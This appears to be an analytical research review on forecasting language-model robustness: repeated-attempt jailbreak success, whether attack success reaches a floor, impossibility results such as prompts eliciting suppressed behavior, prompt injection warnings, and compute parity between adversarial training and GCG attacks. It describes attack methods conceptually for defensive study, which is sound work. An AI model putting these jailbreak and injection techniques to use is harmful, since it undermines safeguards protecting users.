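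No successes in 100 attempts is weak evidence that a request is unbreakable, because the success probability could still be as high as 3% per attempt (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the request would almost certainly break within 1,000 attempts. Longer runs give a better estimate of the ceiling. When *Escaping Alignment* counted only successes on which both judges agreed, 39 of 400 requests remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts on the 3B model, and 43 did on the 7B model. Some of these may still break if given 100,000 attempts.

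Repeated attempts must also be able to produce different results. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of their experiment, one attack had sent the same text 100 times to a model set to give its most probable answer. The 100 results were practically copies of one result, so they were not evidence that the model resisted repeated attempts. They fixed this by making the model choose its words partly at random. The same setting affects defences like SAGE, where the random choices also influence whether the model refuses. On Llama, turning the randomness off cut the number of requests broken from 59 to 16 with SAGE, but only from 96 to 83 without a defence.

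Even a correct count depends on what qualifies as a success. Under a stricter standard that required operationally useful detail, the number of requests broken on Llama behind SAGE fell from 67 to 24. A request counts as broken if any of its 100 attempts succeeds, so a single lenient judgment can raise the count.

### The same results with three different forecasts

An invented example shows how strongly the assumed spread of difficulty affects a forecast. The first column below uses a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 100, for which the formula reduces to ASR(N) = N/(N + 100), a log-logit line with slope 1. The second column uses a log-normal distribution in which the typical request has a θ of 0.64% and one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7. The third column assumes that 20% of requests never break and the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 2.2 and β = 174.

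| Attempts | Beta | Log-normal | 20% never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 23.1% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 95.0% | 78.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.98% | 80.0% |

Up to 100 attempts, the three columns differ by no more than 0.3 points. With 500 requests, the sampling error at 100 attempts is 2.2 points, so an experiment of that size could not distinguish them. After 10,000 attempts, the number of unbroken requests would be about 5, none or 100, depending on the column.

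Counting the successes on each request adds only a little information here. After 100 attempts, the first distribution predicts exactly one success for 25% of requests, and the third predicts this for 24%. Running 1,000 attempts would easily distinguish the two distributions, since about 455 of the 500 requests would break under the first and 394 under the third. A run of this length is often feasible for attacks that only repeat attempts.

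### What this means for defence curves

Defence curves are harder for developers to check because each further point needs another round of adversarial training. Testing a forecast at 100 times the largest defence budget takes about 100 times the compute. Forecasts for repeated attempts have thousands of results to fit and a theory of why the curve bends, but beyond a tenfold extension they still depend heavily on the assumed distribution. There is less reason to trust a defence curve extended by several factors of ten.

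The theory doesn't transfer directly either. It assumes that θ stays the same across attempts, but adversarial training changes θ each round. It also doesn't cover attacks in which each step builds on the last, such as GCG, the attack used for the 2% lines.

The theory shows, however, why a defence measured at one attack budget may look better than it is. Suppose training cuts every request's success probability to a tenth. When these probabilities are small, an attacker can cancel the gain by making ten times as many attempts. In the first column of the table, the success rate after 1,000 attempts would fall from about 91% to 50%, but 10,000 attempts would bring it back to about 91%. Training that made some requests unbreakable would instead lower the maximum success rate, however many attempts an attacker made.

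Zhang and colleagues measured a defence that mostly had the first effect. SemanticSmooth rewords a request several times and takes a majority vote on the answers. On Llama, it reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 50% to 33%, but the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93. Either effect can lower the average success rate at one budget by the same amount. To tell them apart in adversarial training, researchers would have to attack each checkpoint at several budgets and publish the results for each input.

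## Testing whether attack success falls to zero or levels off

If attack success levels off at 2%, the model may have a weakness that no amount of training will remove, or ten of the 500 test emails may be mislabelled. The fitted floor is the same in both cases, so it is important to know its cause before extrapolating from it.

### Where a floor can come from

A measurement floor is caused by the test itself. Suppose a judge flags every harmful reply but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is p, the measured rate is p + 0.01·(1 − p), which falls to 1% as p falls to zero. A judge that misses some successes makes the curve too low, but it can't create a floor.

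Wrong labels have a slightly different effect, because the attack success rate excludes items that the model got wrong before the attack. If a filter correctly classifies a mislabeled email, its answer is scored as wrong before the attack, so the email is excluded. Mislabeled items remain only if the model makes the same error as the label, which a good model rarely does. This rule doesn't exclude items if the attack changes their right answer, because the label and the model's answer were both correct beforehand.

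A threat-model floor appears when attackers do something that the training didn't cover. For example, the training didn't protect against the prefix attack. More training of the same kind may never lower such a floor, but training on the omitted attack might.

An irreducible floor is a level of attack success that no defence of a given kind could get below. A limit on what fine-tuning can achieve need not apply to a system that also has a separate filter or restricts what the model can do. Establishing an irreducible floor requires a theoretical argument as well as experiments, because a better version of the same defence might always get below the level measured.

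Simple checks can separate these causes. Researchers can reread the attacks still scored as successful and count how many really succeeded. They can also give the judge replies known to be harmless and measure how often it flags them. If neither check explains the floor, they can change the attack to see whether the floor depends on the threat model.

### Plateaus in the adversarial training experiments

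The 2024 report from FAR.AI contains the clearest apparent floors for language models. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia classifiers for 30 rounds instead of their usual 10, and attack success rates seemed to level off at lower values for larger models. They also tested models trained against 10 iterations of GCG with a stronger, 30-iteration attack. On film reviews, the attack success rate leveled off at about 50% after 10 rounds for the smaller models but fell below 20% for the larger ones.

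Howe and colleagues caution that the small models seemed to stop improving after using much less compute than the large ones. Showing that the small models can't catch up on an equal compute budget would take many more rounds.

The curves may also have flattened because the training attack had become too weak to teach the models anything new. The 2024 version kept it at 10 iterations throughout training, while the 2025 version strengthened it from round to round.

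With that change, and with more rounds for the small models, Howe and colleagues no longer saw plateaus above 5% for the attack used in training, and robustness to BEAST didn't level off in the range studied either. This is decent evidence that the 2024 plateaus came from the recipe or from too little training, but the number of rounds, the attack schedule and how examples were chosen all changed at once, and nobody has isolated which of them mattered.

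The 2025 paper also shows attack success leveling off among the smaller models in the infix tests. These plateaus look like floors set by the threat model, because the same models kept improving against strings at the end of the text.

These results don't show that attack success falls to zero. The team evaluated each checkpoint on 500 examples, so one successful attack changes the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and the 2% level used for the equal-success lines is about ten emails. Neither version of the study fits a defence curve with a floor and compares it with one without.

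### A fitted floor in image classification

Research on images has gone further. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each color value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best networks classify nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but the best result under attack before this paper was 71%. Both figures are shares of all pictures, so a floor on attack success appears here as an upper limit on accuracy.

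The team adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted the loss under attack with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures and E the floor. Both B and E depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. For perfectly realistic ones, the fit gives E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A straight line relating loss to accuracy (accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L) converts this floor into an accuracy limit of just under 90%.

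Even with the best split between model size and data, these exponents imply that ten times the compute closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap to the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than 10^21 FLOP to train and reached 73.7% accuracy under attack. They estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 FLOP.

They also fitted a plain power law with no floor. The table compares it with their two fits that include a floor, for pictures from one of the better generators. The last column uses their conversion line.

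| Fit | Predicted loss at 10^25 FLOP | Floor | Accuracy at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, no constant | 0.50 | none | – |
| Power laws plus a constant | 0.61 | 0.56 | 84% |
| The same, with a bottleneck for picture quality | 0.63 | 0.55 | 85% |

At 10^25 FLOP, the plain power law falls below the floor in the other two fits. Bartoldson and colleagues' three approaches contradict each other on whether a floor exists, and the paper has no formal test to choose between them. The approaches do broadly agree that earlier work used networks too large for the available compute, and Bartoldson and colleagues consider them mutually supporting. The 90% figure also depends on extending the conversion line far beyond the data, since no network in the study was much above 75%.

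The better evidence for a limit comes from inspecting the attacked pictures. Of 10,000 attacked pictures, 2,629 fooled the best network, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid, meaning that the attack had spoiled them or turned them into something else. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, a picture that started as a horse might now look like a dog, but the benchmark would still count "dog" as an error.

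Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid pictures raises the human estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Invalid pictures make up 7.3% of the test set, and the predicted limit is about 10% error, so a large part of the fitted floor probably comes from how robustness is measured. The close match between the human figure of 90.46% and the fitted 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The fitted 90% assumes perfect training data and comes from one of two fits; the other gives about 87%. The human figure comes from three colleagues looking at attacks on one network. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attacks on more robust networks fooled people more often, so the share of invalid pictures may grow as networks improve.

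Adding ten tokens to the end of an email rarely changes whether it is spam, so this kind of floor should be much lower in the spam experiments. It could be higher for attacks that rewrite a request to a chatbot, because a rewrite can soften the request until an honest answer is harmless, and a lenient judge may still count that answer as a success.

### Arguments that some attack must always succeed

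Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behavior that training has made rare but not eliminated. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Safety training makes α small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues whichever kind of text it seems to be reading. After a prompt s, the odds in favor of the bad component are

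[α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

Suppose each sentence of the prompt adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the second ratio. After n sentences the odds are then roughly α·e^(βn), which eventually becomes large however small α is. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

n = (1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Behavior has a score from −1 to +1, and ε is how close the prompted model's average score must come to the worst level guaranteed for the bad component.

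The result is worrying because the formula depends on α only through its logarithm. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest that ln(1/α) may lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) = 30, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.4 sentences. Training that made the behavior a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence, as would generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one.

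To test the theory, the team fine-tuned a copy of a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters to be disagreeable, and used the copy's text as prompts for the original. They estimated that the original would become disagreeable too after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. They estimated that β was about five times smaller in the model before safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to trigger.

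Any distribution can be split into two components, but the proof also assumes, among other things, that the components stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets and that the bad one keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues show that the proof still works under a weaker form of the first assumption, in which the difference between the components shrinks slowly as the prompt grows. The second assumption seems harder to defend for a real model, which presumably doesn't continue every rude passage rudely forever.

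Wolf and colleagues list further limits. They score single sentences, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a long, useful answer to a harmful request. An attacker can't extract P₋ from a real model, and the fine-tuned copy in the experiment is only a stand-in. The theorem also assumes that nobody adjusts the model's weights or internal activations while it runs. The paper suggests controlling the model at that stage as a way around the theorem, and notes that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model with a small enough α.

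The theorem lets the prompt grow as α shrinks, so it concerns what an attacker with an unlimited budget can eventually do. Defence curves hold the attacker's budget fixed, so the attack success rate could still fall towards zero for prompts of ten tokens, for example, without contradicting the theorem.

Other impossibility results also depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and the wording around it, which the attacker can vary. They conclude that jailbreaks are unpreventable, but they assume that safety training leaves harmful answers among the model's possible outputs. This assumption is realistic for current methods, but it already contains most of the conclusion. They also propose a change to the training objective that improved results on two jailbreak benchmarks, so they evidently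 think better training is still worthwhile.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. Suppose a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten version. If prompts form a connected space, safe prompts come arbitrarily close to the boundary of the unsafe region, so the wrapper must also leave at least one boundary prompt unchanged. A single borderline prompt does little harm, but under an extra condition on how steeply risk rises beyond the boundary, a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through. The result doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt, as most filters do. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that reject prompts. They show under cryptographic assumptions that for some models,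 every filter that runs much faster than the model fails, though they grant that the models they construct may be contrived.

These results show that a successful input exists, or that a filter must miss some, which is a good reason not to assume that the robustness curve ends at exactly zero. The curve plots how often an attacker with a given budget finds a successful input. The results don't predict that rate, so they can't supply a value for the floor.

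### Official statements on prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow those instructions instead of the user's. In December 2025, two organizations with good reason to follow the problem closely said it may never go away.

OpenAI, whose ChatGPT Atlas browser can read pages and act on them for the user, wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, and compared it to scams and social engineering. Its main reason is that it expects attackers to keep adapting. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses so that the company can patch them before criminals use them.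 According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, the company was optimistic that finding and patching weaknesses this way would keep reducing the real-world risk.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre based its warning on how the models work. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. But a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. The agency therefore advised defenders to concentrate on limiting the damage, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports.

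The agency's reason is more informative for extrapolation because it would apply even if attackers stopped inventing new methods. It is specific to current models, and a future design that separated instructions from data would weaken it. OpenAI's reason describes a recurring threat-model floor, since each new method starts with a high success rate until the defender trains against it. Neither organization gave a success rate or a fitted curve, and "never fully solved" is consistent with any success rate above zero, whether one in ten attempts or one in a million.

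### Comparing fits with and without a floor

Researchers fit the defence data with both a plain power law and the power law plus a constant introduced earlier, then check whether the constant improves the fit by more than chance would. A suitable measure of the improvement is twice the increase in the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the observed counts. Because the constant can't be negative, the threshold at the usual 5% significance level is about 2.7 instead of 3.8.

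The amount of data the test needs depends on how far the curve extends. The invented curve in the opening section had a true floor of 2% and fell from 50% to 8% over four points. Its next two points would be 5% and 3.5%. The table shows approximately how the test would perform on this curve, assuming independent samples at each point.

| Points on the curve | Typical improvement with 500 items per point | Items per point for an 80% chance of detecting the floor |
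|---|---|---|
| Four, down to 8% | 0.2 | 13,000 |
| Six, down to 3.5% | about 2.7 | 1,100 |

With four points and 500 items each, the test would almost always find no significant floor, even though one exists. Adding two points further along the curve helps far more than enlarging the test set, because the new points reach the region where the two formulas' predictions differ. A report of "no evidence of a floor" therefore means little unless it also gives the smallest floor that the data could have detected. Researchers can find this by simulating data with floors of different heights, running the same test on them, and checking which floors it usually detects.

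The test is less reliable than this on real checkpoints, because teams normally attack the same items at every stage of training. A handful of ambiguous emails can then keep measured attack success above zero at the end of the curve, producing a significant floor that comes entirely from how those emails were labeled.

If no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is easier to calculate. Suppose each of 500 independent trials has the same chance p of success. The probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^500, which equals 5% when p is about 0.6%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 0.6%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

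| Trials, all unsuccessful | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | more than 99.9% |

The same limit applies to the results, covered later, in which attack success approaches zero as a model reasons for longer.

Even a floor of 0.1% can matter a great deal to a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

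1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

At 0.6%, the rate that a perfect score on 500 trials can't rule out, it would be 99.7%.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because successes can cluster on a few requests. If one request in a thousand always succeeded and the others never did, an attacker who picked a failing request could repeat it a thousand times and never succeed. But an attacker who didn't mind which request succeeded could try a thousand different ones and would again have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

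For the chance of any success in 1,000 independent attempts to be at most 1%, the success rate per attempt must be no more than about 0.001%. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, a developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a success. Over that many attempts, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would be expected to wrongly report about 30 successes.

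## Computing where the attacker and defender curves cross

Defenders could have the advantage even if attack success never reaches zero, as long as attacks require enough resources. Researchers can use the equal-success lines to estimate when that might happen. But "defender's advantage" can mean two different things, and the 2% lines published so far don't show either one.

### Slope and level

Let D be the defence compute and A the attack compute per input needed to reach a fixed success rate, such as 2%. An equal-success line that is straight on logarithmic axes has the equation

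log A = s·log D + c

where s is the slope, c sets the height of the line, and the logarithms are in base ten. Without logarithms, this is A = 10^c·D^s.

The defender has one kind of advantage if the slope s is above 1. When the defender doubles D, the attacker must multiply A by 2^s to keep the same success rate. That factor is about 1.5 if s is 0.6 and about 2.3 if s is 1.2.

The defender has the other kind of advantage, an advantage in level, if a single attack takes more compute than the whole defence, so that A/D is above 1. Parity is the point where A equals D.

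A defender can have the first advantage and still be far from having the second. On their main graph for Spam, Howe and colleagues label the defence axis from 10^−4 to 10^−2 of pretraining compute and the attack axis from 10^−8 to 10^−6. In the middle of these ranges, with D at 10^−3 and A at 10^−7, the defence takes 10,000 times as much compute as one attack. If s were 1.2, A/D would grow only as D^0.2, so defence compute would have to increase by a factor of 10^20 to close the gap. For A to equal D by the time adversarial training used as much compute as pretraining, s would have to be about 2.3.

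*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, describes parity as the point where an attacker might as well train their own model without safeguards. But training a model from scratch takes the full pretraining compute, which is far more than D. This suggests a third threshold, where attack compute equals pretraining compute. In the example above, the attack uses four orders of magnitude less compute than the defence and seven less than pretraining.

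### Why more adversarial training does not lead to parity

Dividing the equation for A by D gives

A/D = 10^c·D^(s−1)

If s is below 1, the exponent is negative and the ratio falls as the defender trains longer. The table extends the example with s = 0.6 and gives compute as a fraction of pretraining.

| Defence compute | Attack compute for the same success rate | Defence divided by attack |
|---|---|---|
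| 0.001 | 1.0 × 10^−7 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 × 10^−7 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 × 10^−6 | 63,000 |
| 1 | 6.3 × 10^−6 | 160,000 |

The training still works, since the attacker needs 63 times as much compute in the last row as in the first. But the defender uses 1,000 times as much, so the two sides end up further from parity. The attacker's total compute would match the defender's after 10,000 attacks in the first row and 160,000 in the last.

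Setting A = D in the equation gives log D = c/(1−s). Here c is −5.2, so parity is at a defence compute of 10^−13 of pretraining compute. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, that is about a tenth of the compute needed to process one token, and the line can't be expected to hold there. Being past parity also doesn't prove that a model is secure. A model with no adversarial training is past parity, because D is zero and even the easiest attack takes some compute.

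If s stays below 1 and attacks already take less compute, a model of fixed size can't reach parity through more adversarial training. A crossing can come only from changes in s and c as models grow:

log(A/D) = c(N) − (1 − s(N))·log D

where N is the number of parameters. The answer also depends on how D changes with N. A developer might give the larger model the same number of training rounds, the same FLOP or the same fraction of pretraining compute, and each choice leads to a different comparison.

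### How the unit can move the lines

The choice of unit can make the lines shift with model size even if size has no effect on robustness. Howe and colleagues don't derive this effect, but it follows from how they count compute.

Suppose that after r rounds of training, the attacker needs k = K·r^s iterations, with the same K and s for every model size. Each attack iteration takes u·N FLOP and each training round takes v·N, because both consist of passes through the model. Then A = u·N·k and D = v·N·r. Replacing r by D/(v·N) gives

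A = u·N·K·(D/(v·N))^s

log A = s·log D + (1−s)·log N + constant

In FLOP, c therefore rises by (1−s)·log N. Now divide both A and D by the pretraining compute, P = 6·N·T, where T is the number of tokens in pretraining. N cancels out and leaves

log(A/P) = s·log(D/P) − (1−s)·log T + constant

The lines coincide if all model sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, but larger models have lower lines if they were trained on more. The table shows the result for s = 0.6 and a model ten times as large.

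| Unit on both axes | Change in c | Attack compute needed at equal defence compute |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | +0.4 | 2.5 times as much |
| Fraction of pretraining, same tokens at every size | 0 | the same |
| Fraction of pretraining, tokens proportional to parameters | −0.4 | 0.4 times as much |

In the first row, the same number of FLOP covers only a tenth as many rounds on the larger model. The attacker then needs about a quarter as many iterations, but each takes ten times as much compute, which gives the factor of 2.5. In the last row, pretraining compute is 100 times as large, so an equal fraction of it covers ten times as many rounds. The attacker then needs four times as many iterations, but each uses a tenth as large a fraction of pretraining compute.

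Extrapolating the FLOP lines in the first row would produce a meaningless crossing. At a fixed D, a 10,000-fold gap that shrinks by a factor of 2.5 per tenfold increase in model size would close after ten such increases, when a defence that started with 10 rounds would be down to a billionth of a round.

The ratio A/D at a given number of rounds doesn't have this problem, because dividing both A and D by P leaves it unchanged. The graphs by Howe and colleagues include dashed lines with a slope of 1, along which A/D is constant. Changing the unit moves all of a model's points the same distance along these lines. Size brings parity closer if larger models reach a higher dashed line after comparable training.

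The headline Spam graph uses fractions of pretraining on both axes, and all Pythia models saw the same number of tokens, so the unit should produce no shift. The upward shift that Howe and colleagues report therefore does not come from the choice of unit, which strengthens their result. An appendix shows the lines for Spam and IMDB in both units. The FLOP versions run from about 10^15 to 10^19 for defence and from 10^11 to 10^16 for attack, and they would show larger models higher up even if size had no effect.

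The lines for Qwen2.5 are shown only as fractions of pretraining. By the team's estimates, the smallest of these models saw about 1.7 times as many tokens as the others. With s = 0.6, this difference alone would raise the larger models' lines by a factor of about 1.24 relative to the smallest. The distortion is minor here but could be much greater in other families. Canale notes that compute-optimal training increases parameters and tokens equally, as in the last row of the table. Larger models in such a family would look easier to attack on the headline type of graph, even if an attacker needed the same number of iterations.

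Attack compute on its own has a similar problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a 20-fold increase in attack compute for gradient search between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 chat models. By the corrected figures per step, the attack needed about one step on the small model and about two on the large one. The rest of the increase came from each step taking more compute.

### What the training schedule changes

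The derivation assumes that every round takes the same compute on a given model, but in these experiments the attack used in training gets stronger from round to round. A model on the 60-round schedule uses about 32 times as much search compute in 60 rounds as in its first 6. Over that range, a line with a slope of 0.9 against the number of rounds would have an average slope of about 0.6 against compute. Howe and colleagues treat rounds and defence compute as equivalent in their summary of results, but part of the attacker's advantage in slope may come from how they strengthened the training attacks.

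The schedule also differs between model sizes, which affects c. A small model on the 60-round schedule uses about as many search iterations in its first 14 rounds as a large model on the five-round schedule uses in total. These defences are nearly equal as fractions of pretraining compute, so the graph puts them at about the same point on the horizontal axis. But the small model has trained on 2,800 newly attacked emails with at most 21 search iterations each, while the large model has trained on 1,000 with up to 64 each.

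If models learn more from harder examples, the large model's line will be higher for reasons unrelated to size. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues attribute the extra compute needed to attack larger models to better generalization from the first round of training. The attack in that round used about 19 iterations per email on the shortest schedule and about 9 on the longest. The larger models had the shorter schedules, so they also trained against a stronger attack.

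A fairer comparison would use only models trained on the same schedule. The four smallest Pythia models trained for 60 rounds and differ 16-fold in size. By the paper's rule, the 2.6B and 6.7B models both trained for 5 rounds. If the lines also rise with size within each of these groups, the schedule can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has published fitted values of c for either group.

### How the conclusion changed between 2024 and 2025

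The team's account of the balance changed within months. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, presented the results in October 2024 in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024). He said that attack compute grew in proportion to adversarial training, a slope of 1, so a developer had to double the defence compute to double the compute an attacker needed. He also said that the two axes had very different scales, with defence taking orders of magnitude more compute than attack. He called the balance "very offense dominated" and said it changed little with model size, because larger models were harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit.

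| | Gleave, October 2024 | Howe and colleagues, 2024 version | Howe and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the lines | not given | 5% | 2% |
| Slope | about 1 | below 1 on IMDB, about 1 for smaller models on Spam | below 1 at every size |
| Level | defence takes orders of magnitude more | the same | attacks on one input still take far less |
| Effect of model size | little change in the balance | attacks take a larger fraction of pretraining, but scale is not enough | defence might gain the advantage in the long run |

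The later paper is thus more pessimistic about the slope and more optimistic about model size. This is partly due to new data, since the 2024 version covered adversarially trained models up to 2.6 billion parameters, while the 2025 graph for Spam goes up to 6.7 billion. But the 2024 version already reported that larger models took more compute to attack, even as a fraction of pretraining compute, and still concluded that adversarial training alone would not solve robustness at greater scale. Much of the change in outlook therefore comes from interpretation.

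The lower target success rate may explain part of the change in slope. By the log-logit formula, the attack compute needed for a success rate p satisfies

log A = (logit p − b)/a

where a is the slope of the attack curve and b its height. The logit of 5% is about −1.28 and that of 2% about −1.69, so the 5% line lies 0.41/a above the 2% line. If adversarial training makes the attack curve flatter, a falls and the gap widens as D grows. The 5% line must then be steeper than the 2% line.

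For example, suppose that a tenfold increase in defence compute lowers a from 1 to 0.8 and the 2% line has a slope of 0.6. The 5% line would then have a slope of 0.70 and the 50% line a slope of 1.02. Judged by slope, the same model would give the attacker the advantage at the 5% target and the defender a very slight advantage at the 50% target. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the attack curves on Spam, the task whose slopes were close to 1 at the 5% target. They reported no flattening on IMDB, where the slope was below 1 in both versions. This fits the explanation, though testing it would require drawing both lines from the same checkpoints.

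A low target also makes the lines too steep at the start, where models have had little training. If one GCG iteration already breaks 20% of emails, the team's interpolation records a tenth of an iteration as enough for 2%. When training brings the first-iteration success rate down to 2%, the recorded attack compute has risen tenfold, even though an attacker has to run at least one iteration in both cases. Leaving out the most robust checkpoints creates the opposite bias, and nobody has measured which is larger.

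### From "slope below 1" to "defence in the long run"

The 2025 paper's long-run claim changes what "advantage" means. In the caption of the headline graph, Howe and colleagues base offence's present advantage on the slopes of the lines, but defence's possible future advantage on their upward shift. Shifting a line upward doesn't change its slope. If only c rises with model size, the attacker will always keep the slope advantage, even on models where a single attack takes more compute than the defence. On such a model, further adversarial training would bring A/D back down towards 1.

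The claim is also conditional, and its strength varies within the paper. The caption says that defence "will" gain the advantage if the trend continues, while the abstract says only that larger models "might" give it one. The abstract's wording fits the evidence better, because these experiments show no sign that the slopes approach 1 as models grow. In the 2024 version, model size had little effect on the slope for IMDB and possibly lowered it for Spam.

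### A crossing point or only a direction

Turning the claim into a forecast would require fitted values of s and c at each model size, and the paper gives none. The forecast would also depend heavily on the size of the shift. If a 10,000-fold gap at a fixed fraction of pretraining shrank twofold with each tenfold increase in model size, the curves would cross after about 13 such increases, or after four if the gap shrank tenfold each time. A reader can't reliably distinguish a twofold from a threefold shift by eye on a logarithmic graph with nine overlapping lines.

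Canale's reanalysis allows a rough calculation for a different target. The defence compute needed to hold a 128-iteration GCG attack on Spam to 10% success grew as N^0.60, where N is model size. (This exponent is unrelated to the slope of 0.6 used above.) The compute for the 128 iterations grows in proportion to N, so A/D grows as N^0.40, or 2.5-fold for each tenfold increase in size. If models of every size needed the same number of rounds, D would also grow in proportion to N and A/D would stay constant. The growth in A/D is better evidence than the graph that size brings parity closer, although the uneven schedule affects it too.

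Suppose the largest model in that fit, with 2.6 billion parameters, needs two rounds to reach the target. Those rounds use about 9,900 search iterations, 78 times the attacker's 128. This gap is smaller than the 10,000-fold gap above, mainly because the model is large and the attack is allowed a higher success rate. If the gap shrinks 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in model size, it would close for a model about 50,000 times larger, with roughly 10^14 parameters. If the original model needs one round, the gap would close at about 10^13 parameters, and if it needs three, at about 6 × 10^14. These figures don't yet include uncertainty in the exponent.

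Such a number is not a usable forecast, because the curves would cross only if the model became robust after seeing about seven attacked emails. The attack would still take 128 iterations at the crossing, so the whole defence could take no more than 128, and it uses 19 to attack each email. Very large models may learn that quickly, but the data don't test this.

The recipe makes such a crossing impossible to observe. Each round attacks 200 emails, so the first round uses about 1,800 iterations on the longest schedule and about 3,800 on the shortest, which is 14 and 30 times the longest attack in the study. However robust a large model is, it gets at least one round of adversarial training, and the compute for that round grows in proportion to N. A/D would stop improving once every model needed only one round.

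Canale proves this more generally. If a quantity is the sum of several power laws with positive coefficients, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates, so a fit on small models underestimates how fast the quantity grows in large ones. Here, the fixed minimum of one round adds a term with an exponent of 1. As that term comes to dominate, the exponent of 0.60 rises towards 1 and the approach to parity slows.

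The choice of attack also matters, because an attacker can use whichever method takes the least compute. On the 7B chat model, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that templates were about 18 times as effective per FLOP as gradient search. If the same gap applied here, a defender that had reached parity against GCG would still be short by a factor of 18 against templates. At the rate calculated from Canale's fit, closing that gap would take three more tenfold increases in size. The comparison mixes chat models with classifiers, so this is only a rough estimate.

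For GCG on Pythia, the published lines therefore support a conclusion about the direction of the trend with model size, but not an estimate of the size at which defence overtakes attack. It is also somewhat unclear how much of the trend comes from the training schedule. To observe a crossing, researchers would need training rounds with far fewer attacked examples, attacks that run for thousands of iterations, and the same training schedule at every model size.

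## Putting an uncertainty range on slopes, floors and crossing points

The rough estimate that attack and defence reach parity at about 10^14 parameters assumes the fitted exponent is exact. To be useful to developers, the forecast needs a range around that number. The range's width depends on how many of the fitted points are independent, and a graph with hundreds of points may have fewer than ten independent ones.

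### How much data the lines rest on

Howe and colleagues tested ten Pythia sizes, nine of which appear in the main graph of 2% lines. They repeated most experiments with at least three random seeds, saved each model after every round of adversarial training, and attacked the saved stages on 500 test items. Under their rule for the number of rounds, one set of runs produces roughly 285 saved stages across the nine sizes. About 240 of these come from the four smallest models, which trained for 60 rounds each. The two largest models have only five each, so the graph has the fewest points at the end that matters most for extrapolation.

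Small samples are normal in this kind of work. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Among the papers that reported how many points they used for each fit, the number ranged from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, so Howe and colleagues covered an unusually wide range of sizes.

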